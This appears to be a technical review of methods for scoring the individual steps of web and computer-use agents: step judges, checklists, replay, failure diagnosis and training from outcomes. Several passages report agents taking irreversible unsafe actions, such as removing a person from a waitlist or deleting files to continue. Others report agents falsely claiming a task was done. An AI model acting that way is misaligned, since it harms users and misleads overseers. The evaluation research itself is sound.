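The same conversion table serves for actions and groups.

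| Contribution | Completed | Partial | Failed | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful, efficient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful, inefficient | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Exploratory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Redundant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two labels, the judge can record that an action worked as the agent intended but was still wrong. For example, an order that goes through but to the wrong address is labeled "completed" and "harmful", and scores 0. In one of Shang and colleagues' examples, an agent failed to turn on Chrome's Do Not Track setting. The steps that opened the settings and the privacy section still got credit, but the agent's final claim to be done scored 0.

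Multiplying by the group score penalizes exploration. Suppose that in run B the judge labels opening a wrong item page as completed exploration (0.4) and gives the group "find the monitor with free returns" a score of 0.8. The step's final score is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Shang and colleagues separate good actions from bad ones at 0.4, so this step would count as bad. Even with a perfect group score, it would only reach the cutoff.

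To find out what the grouping contributes, Shang and colleagues changed how the method divides the run and repeated the test on CUARewardBench.

| How the method divides the run | Good actions accepted | Bad actions caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of five screenshots | 97.2% | 47.2% | 73.7% |
| Whole run as one group | 98.4% | 49.7% | 75.7% |
| Groups by subgoal | 87.8% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
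| Groups by subgoal, formed with screenshots | 85.1% | 75.2% | 80.4% |

The fixed windows and the whole run differ by about seven actions out of 346, too few to say which is better. Subgoal groups have a clearer lead of about 19 actions over the whole run. They make the judge stricter, so it catches about 40 more bad actions but wrongly rejects about 19 more good ones. Shang and colleagues attribute this to a subgoal being specific enough to separate useful actions from redundant or wrong ones. Nearly everything an agent does can look relevant when judged against the whole task.

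Accuracy also fell to 77.9% without the written constraints and to 79.7% without the final review of the groups. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them gave 76.9%, but the cutoff may explain part of the difference. The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than their average, so an average lets more actions through at the same cutoff.

The stricter judge also raises more false alarms. On CUAStepBench, its precision and recall imply about 935 flags, of which about 285 are real errors, compared with about 370 flags and 165 real errors for SeekJudge-9B. Accepting about 445 more false alarms to find another 120 errors might be reasonable when searching a failed run for its mistake, but probably not when deciding which steps to penalize in successful runs.

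Shang and colleagues traced the causes of 63 errors their judge made on CUARewardBench. Missing knowledge of the application, such as which menu held a setting, caused 26. The judge misread the screen in 14, overlooked a constraint stated in the request in 12, and overrated a group's contribution in 11. In one case that better grouping would not have prevented, the request concerned the latest email in a folder. The judge treated a message dated 3/1/2024 as newer than one dated 12/1/2024 and gave the click on the wrong email a score of 1.0.

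### Do checklists let wrong actions through?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a checklist judge such as Web-Shepherd passes actions that only look correct. They give two cases from GitLab. In one, the user wanted to create a milestone, which the agent could do from the "Issues" menu. Web-Shepherd scored "Project information" higher because a checklist item placed the milestone option there. In the other, the user wanted a reply on a particular merge request (a proposal to change a project's code). Web-Shepherd scored opening an unrelated merge request higher than searching for the right one, and marked the checklist item about reviewing the merge request's content as done.

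For each pair of proposed actions, WebArbiter writes and weights criteria that suit the request and the current page, instead of using a checklist, and then names the better action. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the collection behind Web-Shepherd, about 30,000 pairs of actions from Mind2Web, a set of web tasks. They then tested both judges on WebPRMBench, a set of 1,150 steps from web tasks, each with one right action and four wrong ones. A judge passes a step if it picks the right action over all four wrong ones. Ranking the actions at random would pass 20% of steps.

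| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 43.3% |
| WebArbiter variant, reasoning but no criteria | 94.3% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 44.6% | 55.2% |
| WebArbiter variant, reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% | 33.6% | 37.9% | 48.3% |

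Web-Shepherd does much worse outside Mind2Web, as it would if checklists were brittle, but the table can't show that checklists are the cause. The two WebArbiter variants use no checklists, and their results also drop sharply on the other sites. Training on one set of tasks could explain all three drops. The table does show that written criteria, combined with examples of good reasoning, help a judge on unfamiliar sites, but Zhang and colleagues did not give a checklist judge the same training for comparison. They also don't count how often Web-Shepherd passed superficially correct actions.

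The test also provides little evidence about how judges score detours. Its right actions come only from the shortest successful runs, and annotators removed any remaining detours. A judge could do well on the test and still mark down every exploratory step in run B.

Zhang and colleagues also had the judges guide an agent on WebArena-Lite by choosing among five proposed actions at each step. With GPT-4o as the agent, the mean success rate over five sites was 47.0% with WebArbiter, 40.7% with Web-Shepherd and 31.9% without a judge. They took the Web-Shepherd figure from the Web-Shepherd paper, and the two sets of tasks seem to have differed slightly, because the percentages fit 72 successes in 155 tasks for WebArbiter and 65 in 165 for Web-Shepherd. Even if WebArbiter had failed all ten missing tasks, it would still lead, but by only seven successes.

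With GPT-4o, the two judges tied on the content-management site, where tasks follow standard patterns. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, Web-Shepherd led 45.7% to 42.9%, a difference of one task. Zhang and colleagues themselves say checklists remain comparatively effective on this site.

The two GitLab cases also look like failures of particular checklist items. One item named a route through the site, and the other did not specify which merge request to review. An item such as "the order goes to the office address" avoids both faults and would point the judge to the detail it missed in run C. The constraints in Shang and colleagues' method serve a similar purpose, and accuracy fell by 3.4 points without them. A list fixed in advance also applies the same standard to every run, while WebArbiter sets new weights for each comparison. In the to-do case, its largest weight, 40%, went to "correctness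 and safety", which favoured the useless action. The evidence supports using a checklist that covers what the user requires but does not prescribe a route through the site.

### Re-judging a disputed step

1. Write down what the request requires at this point, such as the product, date or address. Do this before reading the step score or the agent's explanation.
2. Compare the page views just before and just after the action, and check which element the action hit. Decide whether the action had its immediate effect.
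3. Read on to the end of the subgoal. Call the step an error only if it harmed the result or a later step relied on something it got wrong. In run B, the agent left each wrong item page and nothing later depended on it, so those steps were not errors.
4. Record execution and contribution as separate labels, with the page view that supports each.
5. Ask a second judge, with a different prompt and no access to the first score. If the two disagree, have a person decide or leave the step out of the training data.

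## Well-rated steps that end in failure

If the outcome label of 0 is correct, nothing on the site blocked the run, and rechecking the step scores doesn't explain the conflict, then the agent made a mistake that the scores don't reflect. It may have made a late error that it could not undo, left out a required action, or stopped or committed at the wrong time.

### A late error that cannot be undone

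Run C is the simplest case. The agent's first three steps were right, but its fourth and last step sent the order to the wrong address. The order was final, so no later step could repair the error. If the agent had opened the wrong item page instead, it could have gone back.

*WebOperator* separates actions that an agent can undo from those that may be irreversible. Safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a dropdown menu, change only the temporary state of the page, while destructive actions change saved data. Before an action, the system treats only button clicks and the Enter key as potentially destructive, with exceptions for buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". After the action, it checks the browser's network traffic. A GET request normally just fetches data, while a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request usually changes something on the server.

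A reviewer can use the same traffic log to decide which steps of a failed run to examine first. In run C, those would probably be adding the monitor to the basket and placing the order. This method is rough, because an agent can remove an item from a basket but may not be able to cancel an order.

Exploration can also do permanent damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while trying out the functions of a booking system. When asked to undo the removal, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. A judge that treats all exploration as harmless would miss the error.

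*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs on coding, terminal and science tasks. Its safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible and none was necessary for the task. Many came late in long runs, when the agent deleted files or freed other resources to continue. Some of these runs still passed their outcome check, so an outcome label of 1 doesn't rule out an irreversible error.

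### A required action that never happened

When an agent's mistake is an omission, a step judge has no step to rate. Suppose the shop in the monitor example fills in the home address by default, and the agent in run C places the order without changing it. Every click worked as intended, and the mistake is the missing address change. If a reviewer has to assign this mistake to a step, placing the order is the best choice, because the agent could have changed the address until then.

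To find omissions, listing everything the request requires and looking for the step that met each requirement works better than reading the run from start to finish. Any requirement without a matching step is a possible omission. A checklist judge can make the same comparison, but only if its list includes the missing requirement.

Some failed runs have no decisive error. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had and that led away from every route to success. They found no single turning point of this kind in about 43% of failed runs. They describe these failures as building up gradually, but the group could also include runs that failed only through an omission, since every step in such a run would be correct. A reviewer who can't find a decisive error should record that instead of blaming the least convincing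 step.

### Stopping or committing at the wrong time

An agent can also choose the right kind of final action but take it too early. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two runs in which the agent's final answer contradicted the current page. In one, the page showed other items with the same rating as the agent's choice, and in the other, it showed that something was still pending. The paper attributes both failures to the agent not checking the site's state after acting.

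*Where Did It Go Wrong?* measures timing mistakes with WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted websites, including a shop, a mail service and a housing site. Each site runs on an explicit model of its state. When the agent clicks something, the model updates the state and the site redraws the page from it. The log therefore records exactly which items the agent opened, what details it had seen and which task actions it completed, without a step judge.

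Each task has exactly one correct target. Many tasks also have decoys that match the target in the list of results and show their differences only on their own pages, like the four monitors in the running example.

At the last state that a failed run shares with a successful one, the method distinguishes three ways in which their next actions can differ:

- **Wrong branch:** the next actions differ, and neither is the final committing action.
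- **Delayed commit:** the successful run commits, but the failed run does something else.
- **Premature commit:** the failed run commits, but the successful run does something else first.

On wrong branches, the failed run most often opened an item page (33% to 79% of cases, depending on the agent). When agents committed too late, 48% of the extra actions by GUI-Owl and Fara-7B were moves between pages, while OpenAI's agent mostly opened items (64%) or searched (32%). When agents committed too early, they had mostly skipped opening items or moving to other pages. The three smallest agents skipped a search in 10% to 16% of these cases, compared with 1% to 3% for the two strongest.

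A step judge can easily miss all three. Ordering the first 27-inch monitor in the list without opening its page would be a premature commit, but the order would look like progress. The extra item visits in a delayed commit look like exploration, although the agent may already have all the information it needs. WebStep ends a run after 50 turns, so an agent that keeps browsing can fail without making any obvious mistake.

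Run C doesn't fit any of the three types, because A and C both commit from the shared state and differ only in the address. WebStep has similar failures, including one where the agent found the right message but reacted with the wrong emoji. Reviewers using this classification would need a fourth type for the right action with the wrong details.

### Failures after the agent found the target

WebStep also divides success into two parts. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before first committing was the correct target. The execution rate is the share of those runs that went on to complete the task. These rates make it possible to calculate how many failures came after the agent had found the right target:

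share of failures after finding the target = exploration rate × (1 − execution rate) / (1 − success rate)

For OpenAI CUA, this is 0.894 × 0.076 / 0.173, or about 39%. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates; the paper does not report it.

| Agent | Success | Exploration | Execution | Failures after finding the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 14% |
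| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 21% |
| OpenAI CUA (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 39% |
| Claude CUA (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 39% |

The two strongest agents failed after finding the target on about 6% to 7% of all tasks, compared with 9% to 13% for the other four. But they have so few search failures that these late errors make up a larger share of their failures. If this pattern continues as agents get stronger, a larger share of their failures will look like run C, where a good search was followed by a bad ending. A judge that mainly checks whether the agent is getting closer to the target will then be less useful.

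One of WebStep's scoring rules may explain part of the difference between the agents. If an agent reaches the right item and knows enough to act but never takes the final action, WebStep counts the run as a success. It has this rule because some models, including Fara-7B, consistently left out the final action. A user whose order was never placed would consider the run a failure. Counting these runs as failures would raise the share of late failures for every agent that has such runs, perhaps most for the weaker agents.

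### Why a good average can hide the error

Giving a run a single score requires a rule for combining its step scores, and that rule can hide a decisive error even when the judge catches it. The table shows the results of four rules on runs from the monitor example.

| Run | Mean | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| B, detours scored 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
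| B, detours scored 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| C, judge misses the wrong address | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| C, judge scores the order 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the judge notices the wrong address and scores the order 0, C's mean falls only from 0.90 to 0.65. The run still counts as well rated at the 0.5 threshold, and it still has a higher mean than B, which succeeded. The problem gets worse as runs get longer. If one step scores 0 and the other steps average s, then

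mean over n steps = s × (n − 1) / n

In a run of 20 steps, one fatal error lowers the mean by just 5%.

The minimum and the product both reveal the error in C, but they also give B a 0 for looking at the wrong monitors. Even with a more generous 0.4 for each detour, six detours bring the product down to 0.003, so an agent that has to explore scores lower with every page it opens. A single false alarm can make the minimum misleadingly low, and false alarms are common even in long runs without mistakes.

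The last-step rule appears to work well only because each of these runs ends with the order. If the agent in C had then opened its order history and the judge had given that step a 1.0, the rule would have passed the run. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of the failed coding and terminal runs they examined ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

For this example, a better rule takes the minimum score over only the actions that change saved data, and gives the run a 0 if the final committing action is missing. B then gets 0.8, C gets 0 once the judge flags the address, and D gets 0 because it never ordered. The rule is based on this example and would need testing on real runs. Like any rule based only on step scores, it can't catch C's error if the judge doesn't flag the address.

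### Comparing runs from a shared state

Comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task, if one exists, is the easiest way to find the decisive error. Runs A and C match until the order, so the order is the step to examine. WebStep can also compare runs by different agents, since its states don't depend on which agent reached them. On an ordinary website, a reviewer has to match page views and account details instead.

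A failed run can separate from a successful one before it makes its mistake. For example, a run might make the same detours as B and then send the order to the home address. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* defines a state to include the item details the agent has already seen, so this run would last share a state with A before the first detour. Comparing it with A would therefore identify a harmless page visit as the error, while comparing it with B would correctly identify the order. The best successful run to compare against is the one that stays close to the failed run for longest.

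### Replaying from an intermediate step

Without a good match, a developer can restore the state before a suspected step, let the agent continue several times and count the successes. Repeating this from the state after the step shows how much the step changed the chance of success. In run C, seven of eight replays might succeed when started with the monitor in the basket, but none would succeed when started after the order was placed, unless the agent could still change or cancel it.

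Restoring the earlier state can be difficult on a website. *WebOperator* goes back to the nearest earlier page that it can reload by URL, then repeats the remaining actions in a separate browser tab. It compares each page with a stored copy and stops if they don't match. Once the agent has taken a destructive action, the system treats all earlier states as invalid. To replay the steps around an order, a developer therefore needs a copy of the shop that can be reset, since each replay on a live shop could place another order.

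An error may also become visible at a later step than the one to replay from. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) uses one prompt to have a model detect clear errors and another to have it choose which earlier step to return to. In run C, the wrong address might first appear on the confirmation page, but the agent would have to restart from the page before the order.

Replaying every step is slow and may reveal very little. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this method on coding agents that had to find the files relevant to a reported software problem. They estimated the effects of 190 steps in 38 runs, using 1,901 replays that took 12.7 hours, or about 20 minutes per run to examine five steps. Only 5.3% of the effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant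 after correcting for the number of tests.

One reason is that the outcome of a replay depended mostly on the task. After adjustment for the replays' average success, the task explained 64% of the differences in how much their results varied, compared with about 20% expected by chance. A step's position in the run and the type of tool used explained almost none.

Eight replays per point also give only a coarse estimate of the chance of success. If that chance is about one half both before and after a step, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so a real change of 0.3 or 0.4 could easily go unnoticed.

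The result applies less to errors like the one in run C. Finding files is mostly searching and reading, so an agent can usually recover from a mistake. Sending an order to the wrong address lowers the chance of success from near 1 to near 0, and eight replays from before the order and eight from after it would probably show the drop. Replay is therefore more promising for testing one suspected irreversible action than for scoring every step.

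### Asking a model for a diagnosis

A developer can also use a model to find where the failed run went wrong. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) first collects evidence for the model to use. It starts by converting the log to a standard format and writing constraints that the run should satisfy. Some constraints come from the agent's tool descriptions and any written policy, and others come from the request and what has happened so far. Each has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step can pass or fail.

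In one example, a customer-service agent claimed that a shop had 11 T-shirt options available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the shop's data, and the count didn't match the claim. For run C, a useful constraint would check whether the delivery address is the office whenever the agent places an order.

The system records each violation with its step number and evidence. A model then reads the run, the violations and, in some settings, a checklist of failure types. It chooses the first step whose evidence is enough to explain the failure and can ignore violations that seem unimportant.

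To test the system, Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs. They first marked every failure in a run and then chose the earliest one from which the agent didn't recover. Labelling took about 20 to 24 minutes per run. The table shows how often a model found the exact step the annotators chose.

| Set of failed runs | Runs | Model alone | Best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
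| Cloud-service incidents (Flash) | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The web and file tasks are closest to the runs discussed here, and the gain on them is only about two runs in 44. The last column somewhat overstates performance, because the best setting differed from one set to another. The runs on cloud-service incidents had a median length of only three steps, which makes their high scores less impressive. On web and file tasks, one AgentRx setting cut the average distance between the guess and the right step from 22.5 steps to 12.4, but that is still far off in runs with a median length of 33. The cheaper version of AgentRx cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the model alone.

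A real violation can still lead to the wrong diagnosis. In one run, the agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety block much later, at step 51, but that block was a consequence of the earlier mistake.

Judges that see the whole run may tend to blame too late a step. He et al. asked the same judge to identify the step at fault with and without the later steps visible. When the later steps were visible, its choice moved later in 59 of 70 runs, by an average of 54% of the run's length across all 70. Two other judges showed the same tendency on a smaller set. The experiment shows that how much of a run a judge sees can change which step it blames, but it can't show which choice was right, because the replays had not identified the true cause.

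Newer models still often miss the first mistake in a run. Rahman and colleagues tested six judges on finding it, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best results were 26.8% on coding tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model they trained on step labels from such tasks did better than the larger judges. None of the runs it was trained on came from websites, so its advantage may not carry over to web agents. For now, a model's diagnosis is a good place to start reading a failed run, but a person should check the step before using it to penalize the agent.

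### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

Step labels are expensive, so it would help to train a judge to find errors using only outcome labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out their reasoning, label each step and then predict the outcome, rewarding them only when the predicted outcome was correct. The idea is that checking the steps carefully makes the prediction more accurate, so training on outcomes should also improve the step labels.

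This worked very well in mathematics, where about 3,200 labelled solutions raised a small Qwen model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. On AgentProcessBench, whose agents use tools to answer questions and serve customers, the same method raised that model's accuracy at finding the first wrong step from 43.7% to 49.1%. Two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points. The two tests use different measures, so the gains aren't directly comparable. But Fan and colleagues also compared the improvements in step judging and outcome judging, and again found a stronger connection in mathematics.

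They explain the difference with a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct:

step information ≥ outcome uncertainty before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong predictions − outcome uncertainty left when all step labels are known

In mathematics, the last term is small because the answer is nearly always right if every step is valid. This is less true of agent tasks. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent may fail without taking a clearly invalid step, by leaving out an action, gathering too little evidence or exploring without getting anywhere. The last term can then be large, and the bound no longer guarantees that the model learns much about the steps.

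If the labels treat each click as correct in the version of run C with the default address, they are the same as for a run in which the office was already the default address. The first run fails and the second succeeds, so a judge can learn to predict the outcome only by checking the address, and the reward does not indicate which step to mark as wrong. Developers who want a judge to catch omissions will probably need to label the missing requirements directly.

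## Poorly rated steps that end in success

If a task labeled 1 really succeeded, a low step score has four possible explanations. The agent may have made a mistake and repaired it, explored because the task required it, wasted a step without doing harm, or succeeded by luck. Training on the outcome alone rewards all four alike, so a developer has to tell them apart before deciding which steps to encourage.

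| Case | What to look for in the log | Monitor example | What training should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired mistake | A wrong state that a later step removes | Picks the home address, then changes it to the office before ordering | Encourage the repair but not the mistake |
| Required exploration | A page that shows a needed fact for the first time | Opens an item page to read its returns policy | Encourage the step |
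| Harmless waste | A page or fact the agent already had, with nothing to repair | Opens the same item page twice | Give no credit, or charge a small cost |
| Luck | A final committing action that relies on a fact no earlier page showed | Orders the first monitor unchecked, and it happens to have free returns | Discourage the guess |

### Telling the cases apart

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) marks up to three points in a run for each repaired mistake: where the error begins, where the agent recognizes it, and where the agent has removed it. In one web run on an airline's site, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" into the address bar at step 4. It recognized the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8. Before marking a recovery, the annotators write down what observable state would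 show that the error is gone, so that they don't credit an agent that only claims to have fixed it.

The web data consists of 273 runs by one agent based on GPT-5. The agent recovered from 66 of 201 errors (32.8%), in a median of three steps, though the slowest recovery took 48. In 22 of the 66 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognized the error, so searching the logs for phrases such as "I made a mistake" would miss a third of these recoveries.

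A step is exploration rather than waste if the agent learned something from it. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses several measures that a developer can compute from a log, including the share of steps that repeat an earlier observation and the share of information-gathering actions that reveal a new one. The first measure would be misleading for run B, where 3 of the 10 steps returned the agent to the list of monitors. The agent had to go back to the list to reach the next item. All four item pages it opened were new, so the second measure would correctly give B a perfect score.

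Duan and colleagues describe an agent that knows one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but keeps switching between their pages before it picks the right one. They count the loop as an error because it stalls progress. A reviewer who reserves "error" for harmful steps would call it waste, but the agent shouldn't learn to do it in either case.

A reviewer can detect luck by checking whether, before the final committing action, the agent had seen a page showing that each requirement was met. Replaying the run in the same shop won't help, since the monitor the agent chose without checking will have free returns every time. Moving the free-returns offer to another monitor would expose the guess, which would then succeed only about one time in four.

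Some successes in Duan and colleagues' data may be of this kind. In desktop and web runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The successes in the last group could be due to harmless errors, luck or wrong outcome labels. Runs in the middle group had at least two errors, while runs in the other groups could have only one, so the middle group's low success rate doesn't show that partial recovery is useless.

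### A sound choice with a bad result

Run B opened all three wrong monitors before the right one. If the agent has enough steps to open all four, opening a wrong page takes time but doesn't change its chance of success. Under a tighter step limit, opening a wrong page lowers that chance.

Suppose the agent can open only two item pages, never orders a monitor it hasn't checked, and always completes the order once it finds the right one. Nothing in the list favours any of the four monitors, so its chance of success is 2/4, or 1/2. With probability 1/4, the first page it opens is the right one and the chance rises to 1. With probability 3/4, the page is wrong, and the agent has one opening left for three monitors, so the chance falls to 1/3. The average is

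1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

Opening the page therefore leaves the chance of success unchanged on average. But a score based on the change in that chance would be +1/2 after a hit and −1/6 after a miss, so the same sound choice would get a negative score three times out of four.

For its second opening, after one miss, the agent can open a new item, which gives it a 1/3 chance of success, or reopen the page it has just read, which gives it none. If the new item is also wrong, both choices leave the agent with no chance and get a score of −1/3, even though opening the new item was the best action available and reopening the page was pointless.

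Judging a choice means averaging its results over everything the agent couldn't have known at the time. Repeated runs in an unchanged shop don't do this. If the third monitor listed is always the right one, training will favour opening the third result, and the agent may learn its position instead of learning to check returns policies. If the right monitor's position varies between training tasks, the gains and losses from opening the third result average out, while reopening a page is still a loss every time.

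### Estimating expected success from completed runs

The replays described earlier for testing one suspected step can also be a way to score every step. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, did this with a Llama-2-7B agent that they had first trained on successful expert runs. A frozen copy of that agent completes the task N times from each step, and

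step score = sum of the N outcomes / N

They used N = 5. The last step of a run gets the actual outcome. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the outcome ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase matches the request, so five completions with outcomes of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 would give a step score of 0.5.

Xiong and colleagues use the scores in training. The agent follows an expert run up to some step and then continues alone. If its next action scores lower than the expert's by more than a set margin, and its run also ends worse, training favours the expert's continuation. On WebShop, the average outcome was 71.3 out of 100 with this method, 66.4 without the step comparisons, and 67.4 with a different method that compares only whole runs.

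The estimates ranked pairs of actions in the same order as hand-written page scores up to 82% of the time. That test used a margin of 0.35, while training on WebShop used 0.01, so the ranking was probably less accurate on many of the pairs the agent learned from. The hand-written scores also rate the page an action leads to. An unlucky item page would get a low score from them too, so the 82% doesn't show that the method scores exploration fairly.

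The extra completions make training slower. Three rounds took 5.3 hours, compared with 2.5 for the whole-run method. The agent had reached only 68.2 by then and needed a fourth round to get its best result.

### Promise and progress in AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues avoid the extra completions by training a judge, AgentPRM, to predict expected success from ordinary runs. It learns the two quantities introduced earlier, Q (which they call promise) and progress. For an action a in state s,

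progress: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the agent might take in that state. On a site that responds predictably, V(s) equals the Q of the previous action, which gives the earlier formula. The judge is trained to minimize the sum of its squared errors on the two quantities.

The training targets for Q come from temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the predictions that follow it in the same run:

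δₜ = rₜ + γQₜ − Qₜ₋₁

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

target for Qₜ = Qₜ₋₁ + Âₜ

rₜ is the reward at step t, which is 0 until the run ends, and γ discounts later values. The parameter λ controls how strongly later changes affect earlier steps, and Xi and colleagues set it to 0.95. The last step's target is the outcome.

Suppose γ is 1, and the judge predicts 0.5 after the first step of a three-step run and 0.4 after the second. If the third step completes the task, the target for the first step is 0.5 + 0.95 × (0.4 − 0.5) + 0.95² × (1 − 0.4), or about 0.95. If the run fails, the target is about 0.04. A run's outcome therefore largely determines its targets, so even a pointless detour in a successful run gets a high target. The predictions become useful only when the judge has been trained on similar steps from many successful and failed runs. Xi and colleagues collected 16 runs per task.

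The judge was tested by using it to guide a small agent, Qwen2.5-3B, through WebShop. In each test, the search kept the best few partial runs and tried several next actions from each. The table shows success rates on 100 tasks.

| Judge | 2 kept, 2 actions each | 4 kept, 4 actions each | 8 kept, 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the outcome only | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Gives every step its run's outcome | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
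| Learns from repeated completions | not reported | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| AgentPRM | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

The agent trained on expert runs succeeded on 46.0% of tasks without a judge. Only AgentPRM and the judge trained on repeated completions kept improving with the widest search. Training with repeated completions used 1.9 times as many tokens as training AgentPRM.

That comparison is less informative about averaging methods like Xiong and colleagues', because the judge in the third row was trained on labels that give a step a 1 if any of 16 completions succeeds. A step from which each completion has a 1/3 chance of success would get a 1 more than 99% of the time (1 − (2/3)¹⁶), the same label as a step that guarantees success. Some of AgentPRM's lead may therefore come from the crude labels used to train that judge.

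WebShop also ended each run after six rounds in this test. Searching, opening a wrong item, going back, opening the right item and buying it takes five rounds, so the agent could not recover from a second wrong item. Run B took ten steps and could not have finished within this limit. A judge trained under such a limit learns that detours make success less likely, and may score them too low on a site that gives the agent more time.

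### The score depends on who has to recover

Like the mathematics labels described earlier, all these estimates partly measure the skill of the agent that continues from the step. Opening a wrong page does little harm if the agent reliably goes back, but seems almost certain to cause failure if the agent usually gets stuck there.

Agents differ a great deal in how often they recover from errors. On desktop tasks where three models all made errors, Duan and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. Suppose a run has a 0.9 chance of success if the agent makes no mistake at a given step, and that an unrepaired mistake always ruins the run. The same mistake would then lower the chance of success to about 0.39 at the first recovery rate, a drop of 0.51, and to about 0.58 at the second, a drop of 0.32.

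Some agents rarely recover. *Lost in Recovery* drove desktop agents off course and let them continue without telling them to go back. One agent, EvoCUA-32B, restored the earlier state in under 1% of cases on average. This test is stricter than Duan and colleagues', which also accepts another valid route to the goal. Explicitly asking the agents to restore the earlier state raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average across the models, so they had some ability to recover that they didn't use unprompted.

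The value of exploring also depends on the agent's later steps, because opening an item page helps only if the agent then uses the information on it. *Learning to Explore* (2026) gives this as the likely reason that a reward estimated from the current agent's behaviour encouraged slightly less exploration than a separately trained reward model did. An agent that explores badly gets low scores for exploring, so training does less to improve its exploration.

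Updating the estimates as the agent improves would help. Xiong and colleagues used the same frozen agent as scorer in every round, so its scores could not reflect any recovery skills the trained agent had gained. A much stronger scorer would cause the opposite problem by giving good scores to positions from which the weaker agent can't recover.

### How AgentProcessBench labels a repair

Human labels avoid this dependence but need rules for what happens after a mistake. *AgentProcessBench*, which covers agents that use text-based tools, has three labels:

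- **+1:** the step is correct and advances the task. This includes finding an earlier error and taking suitable action to correct it.
- **0:** the step is reasonable but has little or unclear effect, such as exploration that adds nothing or a valid request that fails for outside reasons.
- **−1:** the step is wrong or harmful, or repeats a failed action without a real change of strategy.

A penalty carries over to later steps that depend on the mistake and ends when the agent corrects the mistake or moves to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. Under the instructions for model judges, the penalty also ends when the agent resumes useful work without acknowledging the error, which would cover the silent recoveries in Duan and colleagues' data.

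In the airline example, steps 3 and 4 clearly get −1. Steps 5 to 7 are harder to score, because the agent had recognized the problem but not yet fixed it. If the penalty lasts until step 8, five steps get −1 instead of two. Marking recognition and recovery separately would let a developer stop the penalty at recognition and then judge each repair attempt by itself. Otherwise, an agent that needs three sensible attempts to fix a problem is penalized for making them.

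The carry-over rule can help when choosing among finished runs. In a test that picked one of eight runs per task, dropping the carry-over lowered the success rate from 64.2% to 50.9% when DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the runs in reasoning mode, and from 58.5% to 52.8% when Gemini 3 Flash did. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode, the rate rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, which would make these differences seven, three and two tasks.

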